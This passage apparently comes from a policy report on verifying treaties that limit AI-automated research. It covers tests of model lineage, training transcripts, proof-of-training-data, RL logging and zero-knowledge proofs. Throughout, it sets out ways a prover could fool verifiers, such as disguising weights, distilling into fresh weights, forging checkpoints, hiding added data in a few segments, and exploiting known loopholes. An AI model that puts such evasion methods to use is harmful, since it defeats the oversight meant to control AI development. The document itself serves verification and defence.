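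Daily testing multiplies false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest company would have about an even chance of setting off at least one in 14 days. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. This rule filters out most false alarms, but it would let a forbidden model run for more than a quarter of the restricted period before anyone asked about it.

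## Testing whether one model descends from another

A prover that registers M3's true weights but lies about how it made them will pass every identity check. To test the prover's account, the verifier has to compare M3 with the models it might have come from.

### Why descent leaves a trace

At the start of training, the hidden units in a layer differ only in their random weights, so it is largely a matter of chance which of them come to respond to, say, French text or closing brackets. A second run from different random weights may produce units that do similar jobs, but they are unlikely to be in the same positions. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's trained weights and usually changes them only slightly, so unit 17 of the child still resembles unit 17 of the parent.

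The resemblance can survive much further training. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still link the two models in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

Earlier methods used the same kind of trace. HuRef (2024) compares products of certain weight matrices, which simple disguises don't change. REEF compares the models' internal activations on the same inputs, and Horwitz and colleagues tried to reconstruct whole family trees from weights. With a similarity score, however, someone has to choose the threshold above which two models count as related. Zhu and colleagues instead wanted a probability with an exact meaning.

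### Matching hidden units

The null hypothesis, the assumption the test is meant to disprove, is that the two models started from independent random weights, whether or not they were trained on the same data.

For one layer with h hidden units, the test compares the incoming weights of every unit in model A with those of every unit in model B. It then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Let π(i) be the position in B of the unit paired with unit i in A. If B descends from A, π(i) should usually equal i. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to that:

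r = 1 − 6 · Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h · (h² − 1))

With five units and the pairing 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, the sum is 2 and r is 0.9. If the models were unrelated, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, because random starting weights and the usual training rules treat every position alike. Five of those orders give an r of at least 0.9, so the p-value, the probability of a match at least this good by chance, is 5/120, or about 4 percent. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the p-values of all the layers.

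Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, and the test flagged all 69 related pairs. In the results listed for Llama 2, the p-values for its descendants were too small for the computer's standard number format, while those for unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. It did not flag as related two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts, which matters because rival developers train on much of the same public text.

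A prover could defeat this version by reordering the hidden units, which also stops the hashes of individual layers from matching. The researchers built a second version to prevent this. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two intermediate results, so moving the unit means moving both. The second version pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each result, and compares the two pairings. Reordering changes both pairings in the same way, so it no longer defeats the test.

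The second version gives up the exact guarantee, though its results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It also held up well against tampering. When the researchers took a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 and replaced each of 32 blocks, one at a time, with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it, every replacement still matched the original. They also identified which layers Meta had kept when it cut down Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B.

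Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every possible disguise. Most developers of these public models had no reason to hide anything, but a prover under a treaty might spend a lot of computing power looking for a disguise that works.

### Parent, sibling or grandparent

In the running example, the prover claims that human staff fine-tuned M3 from M1, but M3 came from M2. If M2 was itself fine-tuned from M1, all three models share the same random initialization. The test will link M3 to M1, which is consistent with the prover's claim. It will also link M3 to M2, but it would do the same if M2 and M3 had each been fine-tuned separately from M1. Zhu and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish these cases. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a newer score that detects fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized descendants, but it doesn't show the direction of descent either.

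A verifier with all three sets of weights could instead compare how the weights changed. If M3 descends from M2, the change from M1 to M3 includes the change from M1 to M2. In a toy model with two weights, put M1 at (0, 0), M2 at (3, 0) and M3 at (3, 1). The cosine similarity between the two changes, M2 − M1 and M3 − M1, is 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. If the last step of training had started from M1 instead, M2 and M3 would be siblings, M3 would be at (0, 1), and the similarity would be zero. Real siblings would probably score above zero because similar training data push the weights in similar directions, so the verifier would need some known siblings for comparison.

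*modelDNA* (2026) uses this kind of arithmetic to decompose merged models. It recovered the mixing proportions of one merge with a published recipe to within 0.011. The tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, returns a verdict with a probability, and is designed to abstain when the evidence is weak. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares over 110 pairs of public models and reports that the main directions of the weight matrices can distinguish even models with a common base, including ones that differ in the amount of training data or in later fine-tuning. Together, these results make it plausible that a verifier could catch the prover's lie about M1, although neither comes from a developer's secret models.

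These comparisons require access to the weights, so rival states would have to run them inside the sealed audit environment. They take little compute compared with training.

### Tests that need only answers

An outside evaluator may have no weights to compare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that instead sends random prompts to two models and counts how often the first tokens of their answers agree. Because unrelated models also agree fairly often, the test measures how often the suspected child agrees with several control models that are clearly not its parents. It infers descent only if the child agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with any control.

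For example, M3 might agree with the candidate on 48 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. The gap is about 3.6 times the standard error, and one that large would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tests. With many controls, the method requires stronger evidence to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent.

When run with 3,000 prompts on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real links (its recall), and 90 to 95 percent of the links it reported were real (its precision). On the larger of the two benchmarks, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56 to 77 percent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 percent, because the test began to pick up similarities between models with no common ancestor.

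Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a parent and its child, which they regard as a basic flaw in comparing outputs. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the outputs of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed from Llama 2's more than those of an unrelated model did. The problem is presumably worse when a developer trains all its models on the same in-house data. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the developer isn't trying to evade the test, as does *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs only text from the suspected child. Such tests are worth using, but one error in every ten or twenty reported links is too many to support an accusation.

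Kuditipudi's own test looks for traces of the order of the parent's training data, since language models retain recent training text better than older text. The verifier takes passages from that data, measures the probability the suspected child assigns to each one, and correlates these probabilities with the passages' positions in the training run. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities can't depend on that order, so the p-value is exact whatever the data contain.

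The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, Kuditipudi and colleagues got p-values of at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three Pythia models that the test came closest to missing had lost much of their ability to predict ordinary text.

This test could help determine whether M1 or M2 is M3's parent. Both models carry a trace of the order of M1's pretraining data, but only M2 and its descendants should carry a trace of the order of the data that turned M1 into M2. The method can work on a single phase of training if the developer shuffled the data within that phase, though a small fine-tuning set might leave too faint a trace. The prover supplies the data order and could hide the link by supplying a false one, so it would have to commit to the order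 before anyone had a reason to falsify it.

The test has already contradicted one declared history. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, says it was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10^−60) that the training data still contained the duplicates. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports another error in a related set of models, some of which were supposed to have different random starting weights but didn't. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive, so a verifier that finds a false history should consider bad record-keeping as a possible explanation.

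### When the student starts from fresh weights

The weight tests rely on inherited weights, but distillation lets M3 learn from M2's answers without inheriting any of M2's weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent, and *Training Leaves Traces* also groups distilled models with unrelated ones. A weight test that finds no link is correct about the weights, but M3 would still count as M2's successor under an agreement on automated research.

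Similar behavior is still evidence of descent, but similar training data can also produce it. M3's training text is better evidence because it contains text that M2 wrote. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a given model wrote a text by repeating the last part of the model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time. They then check whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and only two retrained copies, the median p-value was about 0.001, though results varied widely. Repeating even 1 percent of a frontier model's pretraining would be expensive, and the verifier would first need M3's real training text.

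Subliminal learning once seemed to offer another clue to a model's lineage. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes began to prefer cats, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models had been initialized independently. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, in which learning from the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher.

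If the effect required a shared start, a verifier could use it to test ancestry. It could give M2 a harmless quirk, have it write numbers, fine-tune a copy of M3 on them and see whether the quirk appeared. Some later work supports the idea that a shared start is needed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that training on unrelated answers gave a student with the same base as its teacher some of the teacher's skill at counting letters, while a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that only networks with nearly the same start would develop the same internal links between a trait and particular numbers.

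Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker than between models with the same base. In the Pythia models, 97 percent of students with the same base as their teacher showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points, but a few of those students gained far more, up to 61 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. Transfer can also be weak between copies of the same model early in pretraining.

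The result therefore seems too unreliable to prove or rule out a shared starting point. A verifier able to fine-tune a copy of M3 will also often have its weights and can compare them directly. The more practical consequence of subliminal learning is that the prover's lineage record should list all training data that M2 generated, however innocuous it looks, because M2 can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them.

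### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work in a technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The group said Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token.

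Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices at each layer, which gave four curves per model. They then rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in known cases of descent, including a Qwen model that its developers had openly upcycled.

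Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model.

The correlation is suggestive, but the method discards nearly all the information in the weights by reducing each matrix to one number. Two curves can correlate strongly just because both rise. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98. Similar architectures and training recipes might produce similar curves without any copying, and twelve models are too few to show how often that happens. Pangu's score was unusual, but some pairs within the Qwen family came close, at about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report, which a correlation can't establish.

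Whether Pangu's training began with Qwen's weights remained unsettled. Matching individual hidden units would be a stronger test than comparing curves, and outsiders could run it because both models' weights are public. The most direct evidence would be Pangu's earliest checkpoints, since a model trained from scratch should begin with random weights and resemble no other model. Only Huawei could supply those checkpoints, and without an earlier commitment to them, outsiders would have to trust that they were genuine.

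### Testing the declared history of M3

Under an agreement, the verifier would have registered copies of M1 and M2 and could do better than Huawei's accusers. If the prover claimed to have trained M3 from scratch, a match between M3's hidden units and M2's would contradict the claim. If the prover named M1 as the parent, it would be strong evidence against the claim if the weight changes from M1 to M3 contained those from M1 to M2. The prover could escape both tests by distilling M2 into fresh weights, but for a large model that would probably require nearly a full pretraining run, which is much harder to hide than a fine-tune.

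Even if a test confirms the declared parent, the model may have had other contributors that the prover never mentioned. Each comparison needs a candidate, so the verifier cannot test M3 against a true parent that was never registered. M2 may also have chosen the experiments and written the training code while human staff started the run from M1's weights. M3 would then descend from M1, and every test in this section would support a history that omits M2's role, which the agreement was meant to limit.

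## Training records and proof-of-training-data

If M2 chose the experiments and wrote the training code for M3, evidence of this is more likely to be in the developer's records than in M3's weights. An agreement could require the prover to keep a record of every training run. The verifier would need a way to tell a true record from an invented one.

### What a training record contains

A complete record would let someone else repeat the run. Training computes each new set of weights from the previous set and a batch of data, so the record starts with the hash of the starting weights or the random seed that generated them. It then lists the hashes of the batches in the order they were used, the code, the settings, the seeds for all other random choices, and the hashes of the checkpoints. Shavit notes that a checkpoint may also have to include the internal state of the update rule. Adam, a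 common rule, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these add 3.2 TB to every checkpoint of the 810 GB model, so the 480 checkpoints in the earlier example would need about 1.9 PB instead of 390 TB.

The prover can include the previous entry's hash in each training record entry and sign the result. Once the verifier holds a later hash, nobody can change an earlier entry without detection. Sending the verifier one hash an hour takes 768 bytes a day. An evaluator checking Anthropic's 14-day restriction could use such a chain to date the last training step, although a company that kept making small updates could claim that training hadn't finished.

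Linking the records of several models gives a lineage graph, in which each arrow runs from a contributor to the model it helped to make. In the "false ancestry" case, the declared and actual graphs might look like this:

```
Declared
  random weights --pretraining--> M1 --fine-tuning by staff--> M3

Actual
  random weights --pretraining--> M1 --fine-tuning--> M2 --starting weights--> M3

M2 --training text-----> M3

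M2 --training code-----> M3

M2 --experiment plans--> M3
```

Weight comparisons can reveal inherited starting weights, but for the other three arrows the verifier depends on records that name the model that produced each piece of text or code. Baker and colleagues list a possible rule that every model used for large-scale inference must have a declared training history, which would at least keep models without parents out of the graph. If the facility also logs M2's outputs for replay, a program in the sealed audit environment could search M3's training data for text that M2 wrote. This search would easily find copied text but could miss text that the prover had reworded.

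Developers have commercial reasons to keep some of these records anyway. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes efforts to build record-keeping into ordinary model development, so that recipients can check claims about a model's data, settings and code versions. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests putting hashes of the training data in an append-only log before training starts, so that the developer can't change its account of the data afterwards.

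A signed and dated record does not prove that the training happened as described. The prover could log one dataset, train M3 on another, and sign an invented series of entries that leads from M1 to M3. Every signature would be valid and every hash would match. To detect this, the verifier has to test whether the declared training would have produced the declared weights.

### Repeating parts of the run

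The basic test comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for ownership disputes. It lets a developer show that it trained a model and didn't steal it. The developer saves the settings, the sequence of training data and a series of checkpoints. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, and repeats the training between them. If the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint, the segment passes. Later researchers showed that forged records could pass the original version of the test.

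Proof-of-learning assumes that a forger wants to spend less on computing than honest training would cost, since otherwise the forger could train its own model. But a state hiding M3 knows the real training history, which helps it build a false one, and it might be willing to pay for the training twice to avoid detection. Shavit called this harder problem "proof-of-training-transcript" (the transcript is the data, settings and checkpoints) and left it to later work.

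### Snapshots from the chips

Even a true transcript does not show what else the chips have been doing. Shavit's scheme therefore starts from the chips. At random moments, the built-in software on each AI chip pauses the chip, copies the part of the model in its memory to storage, and keeps a hash of the copy. The timing is random so that the prover cannot load innocuous weights just beforehand. An inspector later selects chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For every hash, the prover must produce a transcript of the training run that led to those weights. A cluster that both sides trust then repeats parts of the run.

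The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run. Let u be the fraction of the prover's chips used for a forbidden run, and v the probability that a participating chip took a snapshot during it. The chance that n inspections find at least one such snapshot follows the formula for sampled outputs, with u · v as the share to be found.

Suppose the prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each of which takes a snapshot every ten days on average. A training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would occupy 3.8 percent of them for 30 days, and each chip in the run would have a 95 percent chance of taking at least one snapshot in that time. A 90 percent chance of detecting the run would then require about 63 inspections a month. Smaller runs require more inspections. A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,300 a year by Shavit's figures.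 A fine-tune a tenth as large would require about 240,000 by the same formula, or more than two a year for every chip the prover owns.

That is a serious weakness here, because M3 could well be such a fine-tune. Shavit designed the scheme for the largest training runs, where it looks fairly practical. He estimated that checking ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

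Snapshots would also expose a hidden model if an inspector picked one of its chips, since no declared run would account for the hash. But they depend on software inside the chip, so they raise the same trust problems as attestation. Baker and colleagues list values recorded by network taps as another starting point. Shavit's chips would also have trouble distinguishing AI training from other work such as climate modeling. He therefore expects that some chips would have to be exempt at first, and a prover would presumably put M3 on those.

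Shavit suggested several ways to make false transcripts harder to build. The prover could commit to the data and settings before training, when it doesn't know which weights the snapshots will capture. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so the prover would have to commit to a transcript before learning how the verifier will examine it.

### The definition of proof-of-training-data

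Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave the problem a formal definition and a first set of tests. Let D be the true training data in order, S the settings and code, and c the hardware noise that nobody controls. An honest run gives final weights W and supporting evidence J:

(W, J) = Train(D, S, c)

In their protocol, J is the series of checkpoints. A prover who wants to hide D offers a false account D′, S′, J′ that ends in the same weights W. A valid proof-of-training-data protocol satisfies two conditions:

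Pr[verifier accepts (D, S, J, W)] ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr[verifier rejects (D′, S′, J′, W)] ≥ 1 − δ₂, whenever D′ differs from D

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The limit on δ₂ has to hold against any false account that a feasible amount of computing could produce, including one that takes more computing than the original training. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have met this standard. They call their tests heuristic and say that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false account that changes only a few data points.

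They divide the task into showing that a transcript is faithful and showing that it is unique. A transcript is faithful if training on the declared data produces the declared checkpoints. It is unique if the prover can't find another dataset that also produces them. Without uniqueness, the prover could easily cheat by declaring that the run started at M3's final weights and that no training took place. Baker and colleagues extend both ideas to other kinds of computation, including inference. They also suggest requiring that training code have the usual structure of gradient descent, the repeated small steps that reduce a model's error. This would presumably rule out a "training program" that just copies in the weights the prover wants.

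### Committing to the starting point and the order

A forger can exploit two choices that developers normally make freely. It can pick starting weights that already lie close to the target, or look at the current weights and then design a batch of data that pushes them toward it. Choi and colleagues remove both choices by computing the random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r)

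Here d₁ to d_a are the data points, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover picks so that it can train on the same data more than once. One public random generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data. Changing a comma in one document gives different starting weights and an unrelated order. The prover therefore has to fix all the data before it knows any of the weights, so it can't tailor a batch to them.

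The scheme needs an adjustment for fine-tuning, where the starting weights come from a parent model instead of a generator. The verifier could compare the first checkpoint with the parent's registered hash and use the seed only for the order of the data. If the prover claimed that M3 started from M1 when it really started from M2, the transcript would have to show how the weights changed from M1's to M2's. A sudden jump would look suspicious. The prover could avoid the jump by presenting M2's training as the first part of M3's, but then one checkpoint would match M2's entry in the registry unless the prover had disguised its weights.

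### What a model briefly remembers

Repeating a segment of training is expensive, so a verifier can do it for only a few. For the rest, Choi and colleagues use a cheaper test that, like Kuditipudi's, relies on models retaining recent training text better than older text. They measure how well a model with weights W has memorized a passage d as

memorization(d, W) = (average error on held-out text) − (error on d)

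where held-out text is text the developer has kept out of training. In a true transcript, memorization of a segment's data is on average highest at the checkpoint that immediately follows. A prover who made up the checkpoints would have to reproduce that pattern for every segment.

A verifier can use the same measurement to check whether the prover trained on the data in the declared order. The verifier computes the median increase in memorization between two checkpoints over all the training data, then samples passages from the segment declared for that interval. If the declared order were false, each sampled passage would have a 50 percent chance of exceeding the median, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 would exceed it is about 1 in 25,000.

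It also gives an upper limit on how much declared data the prover skipped. By definition, 10 percent of the held-out passages are in the bottom tenth when ranked by the increase in memorization. Passages that the model did train on should rarely rank that low. The limit is

fraction skipped ≤ (share of declared passages in the bottom tenth) / (share of held-out passages in the bottom tenth)

If 4 percent of the declared passages rank that low, the prover skipped at most 40 percent of them, and if 1 percent do, at most 10 percent. A high value doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to repeat.

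These tests need only forward passes. On a 1 percent sample of the data, they use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

### How the tests performed

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then falsified the run's transcript in four ways.

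| False transcript | What exposed it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data | |
| Replacing the checkpoints after the fifth with weighted averages of the fifth and the last | No peaks in memorization | The error on held-out text, which stayed smooth |
| Adding 5 percent computer code, or 50 percent more web text, to one segment | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment | The memorization test |
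| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data | The limit on skipped data | |

Undeclared additions to the training data matter most for an agreement on automated research, because a prover with something to hide will want to leave M2's contributions out of the record. The memorization test can't detect them because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Repeating a training segment reveals any data added to it, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. If the prover adds data to a large part of the run, a few random choices should be enough. If it adds a lot to one segment, the verifier can notice the unusually large change in the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount in a few segments would escape detection. It is unknown how much M2 could teach M3 through that amount of data, and as with answers to research questions, a small share could provide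 much of the value.

The protocol also misses small direct changes to the weights. A prover might mask a suspicious jump by using a smaller step size than it reported, and a combination of tricks might get past tests that catch each one alone.

The evidence for the memory effect is encouraging but limited. The researchers also found it in public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to one billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones, even with only 0.1 percent of the data. In the smallest, the limit on skipped data was too loose to be useful, and the effect faded toward the end of training. If the trend with size continues, frontier models should be easier to check, but this extrapolates across several orders of magnitude.

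Proof-of-training-data is still the most direct test for false ancestry so far, because it examines the declared history step by step. It does not detect substitution, because M2's transcript remains true no matter which model answers the requests.

### Noise and the price of repetition

Rounding differences, which can change a model's output during inference, also accumulate during training. Repeating a segment with the same data and settings therefore gives slightly different weights, and Choi and colleagues measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved:

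error = (distance between the two end points) / (average distance that the two runs moved)

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The verifier has to set a limit on this error that is above the usual noise but below the error cheating would cause. It can estimate the noise by repeating the same training segment several times.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) show in *SciCheck* how hard it can be to set that limit. They trained three kinds of very small network, with at most about 500,000 weights, and reran ten random 50-step segments from each run. On their similar scale, an entirely invented segment has an error of 1. The method rejected no honest runs for two of the networks. For the third, an image classifier, the noise varied so much that the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case a forger trained for only the first 35 steps of a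 segment and invented the rest, and the segment still passed, with an error of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65.

The number of segments checked matters as much as the limit. By sampling arithmetic, a run that is one-tenth invented should pass ten random checks at most 35 percent of the time. In the experiments, 31 to 49 percent of such runs passed, and none passed when half the run was invented. Twenty-nine checks should catch a run that is one-tenth invented 95 percent of the time.

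Nguyen and colleagues also point out two loopholes in their own protocol that an agreement would have to close. A prover who learns during training which segments will be checked can fabricate everything after the last of them without being caught. The prover can also submit honest segments from one run with the final weights of another, unless each segment has to start exactly where the previous one ended. Comparing the hashes where segments meet would prevent this with almost no extra computation.

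Repeating a segment took a fraction of a second for these networks, but it would take far longer for a frontier model. Suppose a 60-day run uses 10,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every three hours. Repeating ten of its 480 segments would take only 2 percent of the original computing, but that is 300,000 chip-hours, or 125 days for a verifier with 100 chips. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to shorten this, though they haven't tested it. The prover repeats the chosen segment on its own cluster and saves checkpoints much more often, such as every minute, and the verifier then repeats one of the one-minute pieces. A piece would take 100 minutes on 100 chips.

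Exact replay, as with OPEN-1B, would remove the noise but would be much slower. Cryptographic proofs of training would avoid the need to repeat the training, but they are still much too slow for large models.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make verification less demanding by checking during the training run. For every update, their software signs a record of the data and of a compressed version of the weights before and after, and links it to the previous record. It also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates while the necessary numbers are still in memory, so the developer doesn't have to store full checkpoints. In tests on a model with two billion weights, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. The method detected added data much more reliably than the memorization test did, which fits what Choi and colleagues said about that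 test.

At that rate, a prover who falsified 300 updates would have about a 5 percent chance of going undetected (0.99³⁰⁰), and one who falsified 100 would have a 37 percent chance. A short fine-tune may need only a few hundred updates, so a treaty would probably have to require a higher rate for small runs, where the extra checking is more manageable.

The weak point is the program that chooses the updates and signs the records. It runs on the developer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't copy it, alter it or imitate its behavior. They built the system to improve trust in published research, and the assumption seems reasonable for a public leaderboard. A state with skilled engineers and full control of the machine is a much stronger opponent. A separate device that the verifier built and brought to the site could choose the updates instead, though nobody has shown how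 to connect one to a large training cluster.

### When the model makes its own data

Most of these methods assume that the prover knows the training data before the run begins. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where the model's own scored attempts become the data for the next update, and the updated model produces the next attempts. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training, and Shavit had noted the same gap in his idea of committing to the data in advance.

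The random seed works because the prover has to choose the data before it knows the weights. In reinforcement learning, the prover always knows the weights first, so it could invent attempts that push the model toward the weights it wants to explain, and the updates would still pass when a verifier repeated them. This gap matters because modern developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and much of M3's research ability could easily come from it.

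The prover can still commit beforehand to the starting weights, the tasks, the training code, the scoring program and the rule that generates random seeds. During the run, it would have to log each attempt as it happens. Engineers already keep similar logs for their own purposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, recommends saving everything the model wrote in each attempt, the tools it used, the replies it received, each component of the score, and the version of the scoring code, since developers often change it. *FSPO* (2026) makes such records partly checkable by using hashes and other records to tie the reported results to the code, the settings, the actions taken and the evaluation. These records also show whether anyone had edited the code without saving a new version.

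To be useful for verifying an agreement, each entry would also need to include the seed and the exact version of the weights that made the attempt. In large systems, some computers generate attempts while others update the model, so the weights generating attempts often differ from the latest ones. The verifier could then check a sample of attempts as it would ordinary outputs, by running the recorded version of the weights on the recorded task and comparing the tokens. An invented attempt would fail this check unless the model would have produced the same tokens.

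The prover must also log the attempts it discards. Otherwise it could generate a hundred honest attempts at each task and keep only the few that moved the weights in the direction it wanted. With fixed seeds and a complete log, it would have much less freedom to steer training this way.

The text would be fairly easy to store. Ten million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, at four bytes a token, take up 800 GB, about the size of one copy of the 810 GB model. *What Broke & Why* accepts logging only a sample during training if the volume is too large. Sampling is sensible for debugging, but a prover under an agreement would leave the incriminating attempts out of the log. The weights take up far more space. A run with 1,000 updates would need 810 TB to store a full copy after each one, not counting the update rule's internal state. The prover could save every fiftieth copy and let the verifier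 recompute the ones in between, though this would add some noise.

Two difficulties remain even with a perfect log. First, the memorization test may not work for this kind of training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that tasks the model already handles well cause only weak updates, so an honestly logged task might leave no trace. Second, some of the data come from outside the model. If M3 searches the web, waits for the results of an experiment or asks another model for advice, the verifier can't use M3's weights to recompute what M3 receives.

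M2 is most likely to be involved in the last of these. It might write the tasks, score the attempts or answer M3's questions during them. Each role gives M2 some control over what M3 learns, even though none of M2's weights pass to M3. The log would have to list M2's registered hash wherever it played one of these roles, and the verifier would also have to replay a sample of M2's scores and answers.

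### Thousands of small runs

Most training runs in a research program test an idea on a small network and never lead to a released model. Researchers discard most of the results. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest platform started one small run a day, a verifier would face about 30,000 new training records daily.

At 10 KB of hashes and settings per run, the records take up only 300 MB a day, and the software that assigns jobs to chips could create them automatically. Leaving out small runs would be risky. Under Shavit's scheme, the prover has to keep transcripts for every run on the sampled chips, because the verifier can't tell from a fragment of weights whether it came from a large run or a small one.

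A prover could also evade a compute limit by dividing one long run into many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from fresh random weights, but that would forbid fine-tuning. A verifier with a lineage graph could instead add up the compute used along each chain of parent models and apply the limit to the total.

Sampling by chip time instead of by run helps a verifier decide which runs to repeat. Suppose the prover disguises M3's training as 30 of the 30,000 runs. If the verifier picks runs at random, it needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of hitting one of the 30. If those runs use 2 percent of the day's computing and the verifier picks random chip-hours, it needs only about 150. The claimed computing doesn't have to match what the chips did exactly, and in honest records it often won't. Scher and Thiergart give the example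 of a developer who claims a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. Unless the record mentions this, a third of the chips' work is unexplained.

Repeating a run confirms only that the declared code and data lead to the declared weights. If the prover truthfully logs M3's training as experiment 18,204, the check will pass, but somebody still has to notice that the experiment produces a successor to M2. Automatic rules could help, for example by flagging every run that starts from a registered model or produces a model large enough to be registered.

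*SciCheck* proposes a different compromise, in which researchers explore without keeping records, then register a complete plan for any run they want verified. This suits scientists who need to show that a result is genuine, and it lets them keep the plan's history private. But under a limit on automated research, the verifier most needs to see that history. Thousands of unrecorded trials may have gone into the plan for M3, and M2 may have designed and interpreted all of them.

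The prover would therefore have to log M2's research sessions as well as its training runs, and link each run to the session that proposed it. When agents start runs directly, the software can make the link. If a researcher reads M2's advice and types in the new settings by hand, the record will list a human as the author, and repeating the run will confirm the rest of the record without revealing M2's role.

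## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

Replaying a model's answers exposes its weights to the machine that does the replay, which is why Cankaya's design seals the audit environment. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover does all the computing on its own chips and sends the verifier a file it can check on an ordinary processor. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they become better than the sealed environment.

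### What the proof states

Suppose the registry holds C, a commitment to M2's weights w under a salt r. M2 receives the input x and returns the output y. If F is the calculation that M2's architecture performs, the prover claims to know a w and an r for which

C = H(r ‖ w) and y = F(w, x)

The verifier sees C, x and y. It learns from the proof that the committed weights produce y from x, and nothing else about w or r. A forger always has some chance of success, but designers can make it very small. Solberg (2026) puts it at about 1 in 10³¹ for *Sable*, a proof system for language models, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

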